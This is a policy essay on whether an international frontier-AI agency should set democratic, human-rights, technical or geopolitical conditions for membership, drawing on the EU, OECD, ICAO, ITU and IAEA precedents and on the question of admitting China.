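# Should an international AI body admit only democracies? Political, human-rights and technical conditions of membership

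## Political and technical conditions for joining an AI body

An international AI body is an organisation through which governments work together on some aspect of advanced AI. They might use it to agree safety standards, inspect each other's data centres or share models. A few such bodies already exist, and researchers have proposed many more. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) cites a survey of 47 proposals. Each body needs a rule about which states may join, and published designs range from a coalition of democracies to an agency that includes China.

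Suppose a group of governments has founded an agency for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the projects that build them, and China applies to join. The agency could ask China to open its large data centres to foreign inspectors. It could also ask the Chinese government to stop using AI to watch its own population, to hold free elections, or to leave a rival organisation. The government might conceivably accept the inspectors, but it is not going to hold free elections to enter an AI agency, so founders who insist on elections have in practice decided to work without China.

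### Four kinds of condition

| Condition | What the applicant must show | Example for an AI agency |
|---|---|---|
| Regime-type test | That it has a certain form of government, with features such as free elections and independent courts | Only states with competitive national elections may join |
| Human-rights condition | That it treats people in a certain way, whatever its form of government | An applicant must end AI-assisted mass surveillance (collecting or analysing data on many people without individual suspicion) |
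| Technical condition | That it meets rules about the regulated activity and nothing else | An applicant must report every training run above a set size and admit inspectors |
| Alignment test | That it sides with a particular bloc, whatever its form of government | An applicant may not belong to a competing AI organisation |

The best-known regime-type test is the European Union's Copenhagen criteria, which require candidate countries to have stable democratic institutions. A human-rights condition can lead to a different decision about the same state. A monarchy without elections could in principle pass by giving up mass surveillance, while an elected government that tracks its citizens' phones could fail. Below, "political conditions" means both regime-type tests and human-rights conditions.

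Tests of geopolitical alignment are easy to confuse with tests of democracy because the states that apply them often describe their own bloc as the democratic one. In August 2026, ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reported that the US government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and the Chinese camp. That demand does not depend on how those countries choose their leaders. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil among the founding signatories of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai. Brazil could therefore fail an alignment test even though it is an electoral democracy.

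A condition of entry differs from a duty that binds members after entry, even if both have the same wording. China, for example, might have to admit inspectors before existing members vote on its application, or it might join on a promise to admit them, leaving the agency to respond if it refuses. Existing members have the most leverage before the vote, because the applicant still wants admission. But a government can meet a condition to join and drop the policy a year later, and an agency with no duties to enforce could then do little about it. Founders who care about elections or surveillance therefore have to decide whether to check only at entry or to keep checking afterwards, and what happens to a founding member that no longer meets the standard.

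### What an AI agency might do

How much a member's form of government matters depends on what the agency is for. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions. Four concern the technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier systems, and giving countries access to them. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping states carry them out, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

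A scientific panel has little reason to admit only democracies. Readers in many countries will trust its findings more if experts from many countries wrote them, and Ho and colleagues recommend broad geographic representation in its main decision-making bodies. A body that sets technical standards has almost as little reason to exclude non-democracies, since a test for whether a model can help build a pathogen works the same way in Beijing as in Paris. Agreement is harder on standards that affect how governments themselves use AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) judges it unlikely that the G7 democracies would agree with China and Russia on rules for using and exporting tools of mass surveillance and censorship.

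Inspectors can normally go only where a government lets them in, so a body that relies on inspection most needs to admit the state that most worries its other members. Ho and colleagues identify monitoring compliance and controlling inputs as the only two functions that clearly help to manage geopolitical risk. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they think the great powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. Inspection also gives members a reason to care who the other members are, because an inspector who visits a data centre may learn secrets that an adversary would want, and security protocols remove only part of that worry.

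An agency might restrict development, for instance by forbidding training runs above a certain size. Such a limit would hold back only the states that accept it, which is a reason to admit every state with a serious AI industry. Restrictions on inputs, however, can hold back states that haven't agreed to them. A handful of countries dominate the supply chain for advanced chips, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China.

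The case for political conditions is strongest where the agency distributes models or computing power. Frontier models are general-purpose, so a government that receives one to read medical scans can also use it to read private messages. Ho and colleagues add that the systems best able to protect against dangerous AI are unusually open to misuse. One answer is conditional access, in which recipients get the technology in return for meeting safety standards and refraining from certain uses. The Carnegie Endowment compares this loosely to the bargain in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Whether those uses should include domestic surveillance is the same dispute that arises over human-rights conditions for membership.

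### Where Chinese developers stand

These conditions matter mainly because China is a major producer of AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, finds that American developers have built every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Other measures also show a gap of months, though its size varies. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. According to software developer Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), three of its American flagship rivals scored 53 and only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, scored higher. The lead had widened again by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put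 Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models.

Leading Chinese companies also publish the weights (numerical parameters) of many of their models, which anyone can then download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. A decision in Beijing about what Chinese companies may publish therefore affects which models criminal groups in any country can run.

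Chinese developers are short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the American company Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI did together. An agency that shared computing power could offer it to China in exchange for inspections, but it would also be giving away the resource in which the democracies' lead is largest.

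### The case for political conditions

Members of a serious AI agency would trust one another with the security arrangements of data centres, the results of tests for weapons-related abilities and perhaps the models themselves. Before a government hands these over, it wants to know how the others will behave years from now and under different leaders. Outsiders can judge this more easily in an open political system, where they can read the budget, follow parliamentary debate and talk to the opposition. In a closed system, they often learn of a decision only after the leadership has carried it out. Ho and colleagues note that some states may be especially reluctant to join high-stakes agreements because they fear that others will secretly cheat. On this argument, regime type is a usable proxy for reliability, which nobody can measure directly.

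Membership conditions also depend on what would make a government keep its commitments, since no world police force will raid a ministry that trains a forbidden model. In a democracy, the pressure comes from inside the country. A judge can order the ministry to stop, a rival party can win votes by exposing it, and an engineer can tell a newspaper without going to prison. Where the ruling party appoints the judges and controls the newspapers, the government's compliance depends on its leaders continuing to find it convenient. Inspectors can make up for some of this, but they visit a few sites on a few days, while citizens live and work in the country all year. If this argument is right, a commitment from such a government is less reliable than the same commitment from a democracy.

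Repression is a separate objection to admitting a government, even one that would keep every safety promise. Watching a whole population used to take an enormous number of people, and AI can do much of their work. An agency that supplied models, chips or training to a repressive government would help it watch more people at lower cost, partly at the expense of taxpayers in democracies. The concern extends beyond the applicant's own borders, since the Carnegie Endowment notes that AI-assisted Chinese surveillance technology is already spreading abroad. This argument supports a human-rights condition more directly than a regime-type test, because it concerns how a government treats people, and elected governments can be repressive too.

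### The case against them

Those who want only technical conditions argue that refusing a government membership does not make its developers' models less dangerous, for example if one helps to design a pathogen. Suppose the democracies agreed to stop at some level of capability while China carried on. At the average lag that Epoch AI measured, Chinese developers would reach that level about seven months later, and from then on the limit would restrain only the states that had accepted it. (Chinese developers may slow down, however, without an American lead to follow.) Ho and colleagues therefore think it may be important for governance to cover all countries, especially those whose companies work at the frontier.

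A second argument against a political entry test rests on sovereignty. Under international law, states are equal and largely free to decide how they govern themselves. An agency founded to prevent AI accidents has no mandate to reform constitutions. China made a similar argument in a position paper for a United Nations meeting in July 2026, which ChinaTechNews reports as claiming that every country has the right to choose its own path of digital development. The argument has force even for those who do not sympathise with Beijing. Many poorer countries had no part in writing the existing rules, and Natorski observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI governance efforts. Excluded governments could reasonably see a political test as one more standard that rich countries set for everybody else. The Carnegie Endowment, which favours AI governance based on rights,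 also warns that strict conditions may drive countries towards China as a supplier.

If an AI body admitted only democracies, its existing members would have to decide which applicants qualify. Two hostile governments can both count the chips in a data centre and compare their totals, but they have no common procedure for judging whether a court is independent or an election fair, and most countries fall somewhere between the clear cases. Natorski finds that states keep the decisive say in AI diplomacy even where companies and civil society groups take part, so an outside panel of experts could advise but probably not decide. The existing members would be the applicant's allies, customers and rivals, and they would be tempted to overlook the failings of a friendly autocracy and dwell on those of a competitor. If they did, admission would depend on an applicant's political alignment rather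 than its type of government.

### Broad membership against demanding rules

These arguments reflect a trade-off between breadth and depth that founders of any international organisation face. Breadth is the number of member states, or their share of the regulated activity. Depth is how far the rules oblige members to do things they would not have done anyway. Greater breadth tends to reduce depth because each additional member that must consent can refuse, and negotiators keep weakening the text until the least willing will sign. The Carnegie Endowment expects a universal agreement on AI standards to end at the lowest common denominator, going little further than the voluntary recommendation on AI ethics that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted in 2021. Broad agreements also take longer to negotiate, and AI models go out of date faster than most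 treaties get written.

A smaller group can move faster and demand more of its members, but it need not consist of democracies. Ho and colleagues suggest that urgent risks may at first need either a group of frontier AI states or a group of aligned states with relevant expertise. China belongs only to the first. An agreement between the United States and China alone, with inspectors in the largest data centres of both, would cover most of the frontier. A state may also accept stricter rules on some subjects than on others. The Chinese government might accept strict rules on training runs but none on surveillance, in which case adding a human-rights condition could prevent the agency from securing the training rules too.

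Founders can vary the conditions of membership by creating several bodies. The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members. For example, a scientific panel could be open to all countries while a smaller club shares advanced models. No institution in such a system has authority over the others, so there are gaps between them, and a government that dislikes one institution's rules can turn to another.

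An AI body can also start with a few members and admit more later. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is a model for this. It wrote demanding standards and rated other countries against them. Banks cut their dealings with the countries it blacklisted, and the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council came to accept its standards. Many states that are not full members also follow them. The method worked because few countries can do without access to foreign banks. An AI club would need a comparable means of pressure, such as control over access to chips or a ban on importing uncertified AI products, and this would have less effect on a country with capable models of its own. Ho and colleagues caution that clubs make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries afterwards. The Carnegie Endowment warned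 in 2024 that rival coalitions might copy the method. Since WAICO was founded in July 2026, governments turned away by an agency of democracies have been able to apply there instead.

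## Democracy as an entry condition: the European Union and the OECD

The European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) both expect new members to be democracies, and both have handled enough applications to show how such a condition works. EU members make binding law together, while governments use the OECD mainly to compare policies and agree standards on subjects such as tax and bribery. The OECD also hosts the intergovernmental Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI).

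### The Copenhagen criteria

In June 1993 the European Council, the meeting of EU member states' leaders, agreed in Copenhagen that the formerly communist countries of central and eastern Europe could join the EU if they met certain conditions. The political condition is that a candidate has achieved "stability of institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights" and the protection of minorities. This combines a regime-type test with a human-rights condition. The requirement of "stability" also makes it hard for a country to qualify on the basis of one free election.

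The criteria contain no score or threshold, so much depends on who applies them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines each candidate and publishes regular reports. The member governments decide, and they must agree unanimously both to open talks and to admit a new member. The European Parliament must also consent, and every member state must ratify the accession treaty. A single government can therefore stop a candidate for reasons unrelated to democracy. Greece delayed the start of North Macedonia's talks for almost a decade because it objected to the country's name.

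### Like-mindedness at the OECD

The article on new members in the OECD's founding convention sets no political condition. The OECD's Council, where every member has a seat, may invite any government prepared to take on the obligations of membership. In practice members have looked for "like-mindedness", and in 2004 a working group of ambassadors tried to define it. Its chairman, Noboru (2004), described like-minded countries in *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach* as those that broadly share values, or are "more-like-us". The ambassadors agreed on two criteria, a market economy and democratic principles. Human rights, the rule of law and income per head had only partial support, and Noboru concluded that no uniform definition had unanimous support.

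The OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017) keeps like-mindedness as one of four unranked criteria. The others are whether the country is a significant player, whether both sides would benefit, and how its entry would affect the global balance of the membership. OECD staff collect evidence on each candidate, including outside indicators of corruption, human rights and the rule of law, but the framework names no index of democracy among them. The standard form has a line for "government type" but does not specify which types would pass. The Council then decides on the basis of "Members' judgement".

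The OECD once saw China as a possible member. In 2007 OECD ministers chose China as one of five large economies for closer cooperation "with a view to possible membership".

The OECD's language became firmer in 2021. *Trust in Global Co-operation*, the vision statement that members adopted for its sixtieth anniversary, states that prospective members "shall be like-minded" and "shall share our core values", among them democracy, the rule of law and human rights. In a ministerial statement that October, the OECD (2021) described its members as "38 like-minded democracies". The 38 included Hungary and Turkey, which V-Dem, a research project in Sweden that grades political systems, classified at the time as electoral autocracies, meaning that they held multiparty elections on unfair terms. Some delegations had already told Noboru's group in 2004 that it would be inappropriate to set standards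 that some existing members could not meet.

### Why they ask for democracy

The EU has practical reasons to admit only democracies. Courts in one member state have to act on the decisions of courts in another, usually without reopening the case. If Polish prosecutors issue a European arrest warrant for someone in Dublin, an Irish judge normally has to hand that person over. In 2018 an Irish judge hesitated because of the Polish government's changes to Poland's courts, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a judge may refuse where the suspect faces a real risk of an unfair trial. Ministers from every member state also vote, often by majority, on rules that apply in all of them, so a government that was not freely elected would help write the law for the other members.

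The OECD has no such powers. It works by consensus and by peer review, in which officials from other countries question a government about its policies. Noboru argued that only countries with well-entrenched democratic principles could add much to this process, because the right policy on health or taxation depends on how a society defines fairness and how much it values human life. This is not very convincing as a general rule, since Singapore, which is not a member, surely has something to teach other governments about running a port or a pension fund. Noboru's report also recommends admitting significant players, partly because existing members need to influence their policies, while accepting that this might dilute like-mindedness.

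Davis (2016) argues in *More than Just a Rich Country Club* that the OECD depends on members caring what the others think of them, because it has weak means of enforcement. A government that wants to resemble the rich democracies will mind their criticism. Davis also argues that states join largely for the status of belonging to that group, which gives existing members a reason to keep it exclusive.

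### Which reasons apply to an AI agency

An agency that inspects data centres doesn't need most of this trust. If international inspectors count the chips in a Chinese facility and read the meters themselves, the result doesn't depend on whether Chinese courts are independent. But the agency would face the EU's problem if it let each government's own regulator inspect its companies and asked other members to accept the certificates. Members would have little reason to trust a certificate from a regulator that takes orders from the ruling party, just as they would have little reason to trust a warrant from a court that does. Founders who want to include China therefore have a strong reason to pay for international inspectors.

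Under consensus, a member could also veto a finding against itself, and democracies would be tempted to do this too. Taking away the inspected state's vote would deal with the problem more directly than making democratic elections a condition of membership.

The EU's reasoning applies much better to an agency that shares powerful models. Suppose it gives ten governments the weights of a model that finds flaws in software, so that they can repair their own networks. Each government relies on the other nine to guard their copies and to punish officials who use the model for break-ins or to spy on the opposition. Outsiders can't easily see what a ministry does with a model on its own servers, so security depends partly on independent courts and a free press in each country. The agency could reduce this dependence by keeping the weights and letting members use the model through a monitored service,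 where it could detect some misuse and cut off the member responsible. Democracy would be an incomplete safeguard in either case, since an elected government can have poor computer security or want the model for attacks of its own.

### Dictatorships in the OECD

The OECD began work in 1961 with 20 members, including two dictatorships, Portugal under António Salazar and Spain under Francisco Franco. Turkey was under military rule when it signed the convention in December 1960. Davis attributes Turkey's place to its NATO membership and its share of aid from the Marshall Plan, the American programme for rebuilding Europe after the war. Portugal also belonged to NATO and Spain had American military bases, so the founders were in effect selecting members by geopolitical alignment.

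In 1973, OECD founding members Spain and Portugal were still dictatorships, and army officers had ruled Greece, another founding member, since 1967. Yet Noboru wrote that the OECD that year "seemed to be comprised of all democratic societies" and significant market economies. The European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor, was stricter. Franco's government applied for closer ties in 1962, but membership talks with Spain began only after his death. The difference fits the two bodies' powers, since a dictatorship in the OECD could not vote on other members' laws, as it could have in the EEC.

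Later practice has been mixed. Mexico, which Davis counts among the non-democracies that the OECD admitted, joined in 1994, when the same party had held power for 65 years. Davis also compared how long countries took to join and found that democracies and countries geopolitically aligned with existing members tended to join earlier, even after controlling for region and the main economic measures. Openness to trade and foreign finance did not predict which countries joined. Democracy evidently matters for admission to the OECD, but it has never been the only political consideration.

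The OECD opened accession talks with Russia in 2007, although Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, had already downgraded the country to "not free". Members suspended the talks in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The OECD (2022) formally ended them on 25 February 2022, the day after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. Members took both steps after Russia attacked a neighbour, although political control inside Russia had been tightening for years.

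Indonesia's candidacy is easier to reconcile with the stated values. When it opened talks in February 2024, the OECD (2024) called Indonesia the "world's third largest democracy". The OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions with Indonesia* (2024) requires candidates to pursue policies consistent with the shared values as well as profess them. The roadmap the OECD (2024) adopted a month later asks for like-mindedness in "statements and actions", including a willingness to accept peer review and to seek consensus. More than two dozen committees examine subjects from insurance to fisheries, but none is devoted to elections, so the Council makes the judgement about democracy, and its final decision must be unanimous.

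The unanimity rule has already brought relations with Israel into Indonesia's application to join the OECD. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia-Israel relations* describes an Israeli press report about a letter from the OECD's secretary-general. According to that report, the Council had agreed that Indonesia must establish diplomatic relations with every member, including Israel, before any decision to admit it. Indonesia denied this. Whatever the letter contained, Israel can block the application because it has a vote.

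Indonesia's technical reviews for OECD membership began in September 2025 and were still under way in late November 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia advances reviews across 25 policy areas in bid to join OECD* (2026). Indonesia's membership of China's WAICO has not stopped them.

### Does the offer of membership change governments?

Supporters of political conditions often hope that excluded states will reform in order to get in. The EU has given researchers the best chance to test this, because it made different offers to different neighbours. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2007), in *EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighborhood*, studied 36 post-communist and Mediterranean countries from 1988 onwards. They graded the size of the EU's offer to each country in each year, from a loose partnership through association (a closer agreement with market access) to full membership.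 They also graded how credible the EU's threats and promises were. They compared these offers with the country's political rights four years later, on a Freedom House scale that they converted to run from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy).

The table gives the estimated difference in that score between countries with each offer and countries with no tangible offer. The first column of figures compares all countries and years together. The second uses only changes over time within each country, which removes permanent differences between countries such as Poland and Syria.

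| What the EU offered | All countries and years | Within each country |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership, high credibility | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Association, low credibility | +1.7 | −0.6 |
| Association, high credibility | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Membership, low credibility | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Membership, high credibility | +3.2 | +1.2 |

Both sets of estimates control for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU and the number of democratic neighbours. An offer of membership is associated with more democracy in both, but the within-country estimate is less than half as large, at a little over one point. The within-country estimate is more informative because the countries that received the offer differed from the others in many lasting ways. Weaker offers had small or inconsistent effects. When Schimmelfennig and Scholtz used civil liberties as the outcome instead of political rights, only a highly credible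 offer of membership kept a statistically significant effect. In the journal version, Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) again report a strong effect where the EU offered membership.

Even one point may overstate the offer's effect, because some of the democratic gains that followed would probably have come without it. After 1989 many voters in central Europe wanted both democracy and a place in the EU, and the EU made its best offers to countries where reform looked likely to succeed. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz control for wealth and for contact with democracies, but they have no measure of how much a country's people or leaders wanted to join.

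The effect does not necessarily last, either. Nakai's *The democratic backsliding paradigm in enlarged European Union countries* used V-Dem data to follow 18 countries and found democratic decline in Poland, Hungary, Serbia and Turkey. Poland and Hungary were already members. The EU can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other governments agree that it has seriously breached the common values, and for years Poland and Hungary could rely on each other's veto. The EU later pressured both by withholding money. An AI agency could similarly cut off access to computing power or to a model it hosts, but it could not take back weights that a member had already copied.

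Serbia and Turkey became less democratic while they were candidates. European Western Balkans' *Research presented in Berlin* (2026) reports that either the Commission or local civil society found flaws in nearly a quarter of the laws that six Western Balkan candidates passed between 2020 and 2025 on "Fundamentals", the EU's term for an area that includes courts and basic rights. Aleksandar Ivković, a researcher at the Centre for Contemporary Politics, attributed the backsliding to the interests of the ruling elites, who would otherwise have lost some control over the state and its resources. International IDEA's *The EU is not a magic wand for democracy* likewise treats domestic political will as a requirement for reform.

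### A state that is not seeking the prize

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz explain that free elections and independent courts reduce a ruling party's power, so the EU must offer a reward large enough to compensate for that. The party must also believe that the EU will admit the country if it reforms and refuse if it doesn't. The EU's threat of refusal was believable because its neighbours needed its market far more than it needed theirs.

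China's position towards an AI agency would be nearly the reverse of Poland's towards the EU. The Communist Party would be risking its hold on power in return for safety research and perhaps some computing power, which is much less than the EU offered Poland. The threat of exclusion would also be weak, since the founders would need China to cover frontier AI. Chinese leaders could reasonably wait for them to drop the democracy condition. No past case is closely comparable. The EU offered Russia, the one great power among its neighbours, partnership but never membership.

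A democracy may also decline membership. At the time of Davis's study, Brazil had stayed out of the OECD despite encouragement to join, because its leaders preferred to associate with developing countries. It applied in 2017, after a change of government.

Smaller rewards can still persuade governments to make more limited changes. In Davis's case studies, Japan, Mexico, South Korea and the Czech Republic changed their regulations and trade policies to join the OECD, even though it offered them little beyond status and advice that non-members could also obtain. An AI agency might likewise persuade China to accept reporting or inspections, since neither would require the Communist Party to risk losing an election.

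## Technical agencies open to all governments: ICAO, the ITU and the IAEA

Three long-established agencies admit governments regardless of how they rule. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for international flights. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and publishes telecommunications standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States belong to all three.

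### What a government must do to join

| Agency | States in the United Nations | States outside it |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Ratify or adhere to the Chicago Convention; no vote | Wartime neutrals adhere in the same way; others need UN approval, a four-fifths vote of ICAO's Assembly and the consent of any country they attacked in the Second World War |
| ITU | Accede to the ITU's Constitution and Convention; no vote | Approval by two-thirds of the members |
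| IAEA | Recommendation by the Board of Governors and approval by the General Conference, unless the state signed the IAEA's Statute in its first 90 days | The same recommendation and approval |

ICAO's membership rules, in Articles 92 and 93 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, reflect the war being fought at the time. A neutral dictatorship could join as easily as an Allied democracy, while Italy and Japan needed the consent of the countries they had attacked. ICAO admitted Italy at its first Assembly in May 1947 with 31 votes, and three of the 34 accredited delegations were absent, according to the Northern Advocate's *Italy Admitted To Membership Of ICAO* (1947). Article 2 of the ITU's Constitution explicitly lists universal participation as an aim.

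Of the three agencies, the IAEA comes closest to setting a political condition for membership. Under Article IV of its Statute, members must decide whether an applicant can and will carry out its obligations, giving "due consideration" to whether it will act in accordance with the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. Those purposes include respect for human rights, so a member could find some support in the text for objecting to a repressive applicant. But the Charter's principles also include the equality of states and non-interference in their domestic affairs, and the Charter never uses the word "democracy". The General Conference has approved Libya, North Korea and China under this clause.

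The technical conditions for entry are light too. ICAO doesn't inspect a country's airports before admitting it, and the IAEA can admit a state that has not opened its reactors to inspectors. Governments accept inspections by signing a separate safeguards agreement, usually because the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires one. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined that treaty. The founders of an AI agency could likewise admit almost any state, but require a government to sign a second agreement accepting inspections before it received chips or access to models.

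### The functional argument

In October 1947, five months after ICAO shut out Spain, Australia's prime minister complained to his foreign minister that the exclusion was "certainly anomalous" (Chifley 1947, *Chifley to Evatt*). ICAO existed to make air transport standard and safe, and its members' airlines were still flying to Spain and across it. A pilot over Madrid needs the same altitude rules and radio procedures whether Francisco Franco or an elected government rules Spain. On this view, everyone who takes part in an activity should belong to the agency that regulates it.

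The same reasoning applies to the ITU and the IAEA. A transmitter in one country can drown out an emergency channel in the next. When a Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before Moscow announced the accident. Within five months, IAEA members, including the Soviet Union, had agreed on a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. The same convention, if limited to democracies, would not have covered another Soviet accident.

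Microsoft asked outside experts to study ICAO, the IAEA and other bodies as possible models for AI. In the resulting report, *Global Governance* (2024), Microsoft notes that someone in one country could use an AI system built in another to harm people in a third, for example through a cyberattack. Microsoft sells AI in many countries and would gain from common rules, but the observation is sound and supports broad membership for any agency that deals with such risks.

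ICAO and the ITU can admit governments without much checking because a government that breaks their rules harms itself. Governments want their airlines to land abroad, and other governments can turn away planes they consider unsafe, as the European Union does with the airlines on its safety blacklist. A country that ignores the radio frequency plan suffers interference itself. An AI agency would lack this advantage, because a company can train a dangerous model without permission from other countries. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to AI, and the IAEA needs inspectors.

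### Spain in 1947

ICAO came into being in April 1947 and departed from neutrality the next month, when its first Assembly voted to remove Spain. Spain had ratified the convention only that March.

In December 1946 the UN General Assembly, in *Relations of Members of the United Nations with Spain*, recommended barring Franco's government from every agency linked to the UN. It objected partly to Franco's conduct, since he had sent troops to fight beside Germany against the Soviet Union, and partly to the regime itself, which a UN subcommittee had found to be fascist in "origin, nature, structure and general conduct". The ban was to last until Spain had a "new and acceptable government", and the Assembly also called for freedom of speech and a prompt, free election. This was in effect a test of regime type, but the Assembly applied it only to Spain. Portugal was also a dictatorship and kept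 its place in ICAO.

ICAO had no rule for removing a member on such grounds, so its Assembly wrote one, Article 93 *bis*, which is reproduced in the UK Treaty Series' *Protocol relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1961). A state automatically ceases to be a member if the UN General Assembly recommends barring its government from UN agencies. It also loses membership if the UN expels it, unless the General Assembly recommends otherwise. To return, it needs the approval of both the General Assembly and a majority of ICAO's Council. Aviation officials therefore leave it to the UN to judge a government's character.

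The amendment needed 28 ratifications and did not take effect until 20 March 1961. Spain had stopped taking part in 1947 anyway, and by 1961 it had been back for years.

Several governments disliked the policy from the start. The Irish cabinet told its delegation to oppose Spain's exclusion, according to the Royal Irish Academy's *Extract from the minutes of a meeting of the Cabinet* (1947). Frederick Boland, the head of Ireland's foreign ministry, reported in June that similar steps were under way at the ITU and the Universal Postal Union. In a *Confidential circular from Frederick H. Boland to all heads of missions* (1947), he called the policy "unjustified and hypocritical" in principle and dangerous in practice. He added that many delegates who had to support the policy in public had privately applauded the Irish. Peru's delegation offered to resign because it had voted against Spain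 when its foreign ministry wanted it to abstain.

Australia tried that autumn to exempt technical agencies from the ban. The Australian delegation at the United Nations (1947) sounded out other governments and found that most Latin American states and the whole Soviet group opposed any relaxation. The Soviet group was thus insisting that Spain hold a free election, which its own members would not have done. Britain, the United States and India agreed with Australia about the technical agencies but would not support a resolution, because they expected a violent debate in which opponents would call them friends of Franco. A week later, the delegation told Canberra, a paragraph reaffirming the 1946 resolution won 29 votes to 16 and so fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed, but the original ban stayed in place.

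The General Assembly lifted the ban on Spain in November 1950, after seven Latin American countries and the Philippines had proposed withdrawing the resolution, as Time's *United Nations Back to Reality* reported. Spain had not met the condition. Franco stayed in power until his death in 1975 and never held a free national election. Other governments dropped the condition because the Cold War had changed what they wanted from him.

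### South Africa, Taiwan and Russia

The campaign against apartheid South Africa lasted much longer and came mainly from newly independent African states, with support from other developing countries and the Soviet bloc. ITU members excluded the South African delegation from the union's main conference in 1965 and from all its conferences and meetings in 1973. ICAO's Assembly decided in 1971 to stop inviting South Africa to any meeting that the Chicago Convention did not entitle it to attend. In 1977 the IAEA's Board of Governors gave South Africa's seat to Egypt, and two years later the agency's General Conference rejected the South African delegates' credentials.

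Apartheid was a system of racial repression that also denied most South Africans the vote, so the objection to South Africa concerned both human rights and the form of government. The states that pressed it did not propose a general rule for membership. Several were one-party states, and many developing countries later objected when Europeans attached political conditions to agreements with them.

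None of the three agencies expelled South Africa. It lost seats, invitations and the right to speak, but it remained a member and returned to full participation around the time of its first democratic election in 1994. IAEA inspectors kept their access to the South African reactors already under safeguards, because the safeguards agreements did not depend on the country's seat on the Board. The loss of that seat did not give inspectors access to any other sites, and South Africa was secretly building nuclear weapons.

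Taiwan is outside all three agencies for a different reason: the dispute over whether it is a state. The government in Taipei represented China in each of them until October 1971, when the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing and the agencies followed. Taiwan was then under martial law. It has held free elections since the 1990s, but this has not changed its exclusion. Its air traffic controllers manage busy airspace, yet Taiwan has no vote on the standards they apply. As a partial solution, the IAEA still inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that involves the United States. An AI agency that took its membership list from the UN would need a similar arrangement, since Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips.

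The Russian case concerns conduct in aviation, the activity ICAO regulates. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, closing off Ukrainian airspace by force, and put hundreds of leased foreign aircraft on its own register without their owners' consent. That October it failed to win re-election to ICAO's Council, the 36-member body that adopts the standards. ch-aviation's *Russia loses ICAO governing council re-election bid* reports that members had never before voted a country off the Council. The EU's transport commissioner, Adina Vălean, insisted beforehand that "This is not about politics," which is hard to accept entirely because the governments campaigning against Russia were also arming Ukraine. But members did not vote against autocracies in general. China won 148 votes, as many as France and Britain and four more than Canada.

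Russia lost influence over the rules but still had to follow them, and other governments could still use ICAO's procedures against it. Australia and the Netherlands brought a case over the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, and in May 2025 the Council found Russia responsible.

Penalties for conduct work differently from a test at entry, even when the same governments support both. Russia could regain its seat by changing how it treats other countries and their aircraft, whereas Spain would have had to replace its government. A penalty can also be partial. If China broke a rule on training runs, an AI agency could take away its vote or its access to shared models while inspectors continued to visit its data centres. If the agency refused to admit China at all, it would lose the inspections too.

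### Political values in technical standards

Some critics think that technical agencies are not really neutral, because rules that seem technical can favour one kind of government. Their best evidence comes from the ITU.

In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise the ITU's treaty on international telecommunications. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the revised treaty, 89 signed and 55 did not. The disputed text included an article on unwanted bulk messages. A network can hardly filter spam without examining messages, so opponents feared that governments would cite the article to justify censorship. They also objected to provisions on network security and to a resolution that gave the ITU a role in internet policy. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia signed, while the United States, Japan and most EU countries refused. The split did not follow regime type exactly, since Brazil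 and South Korea, both democracies, also signed.

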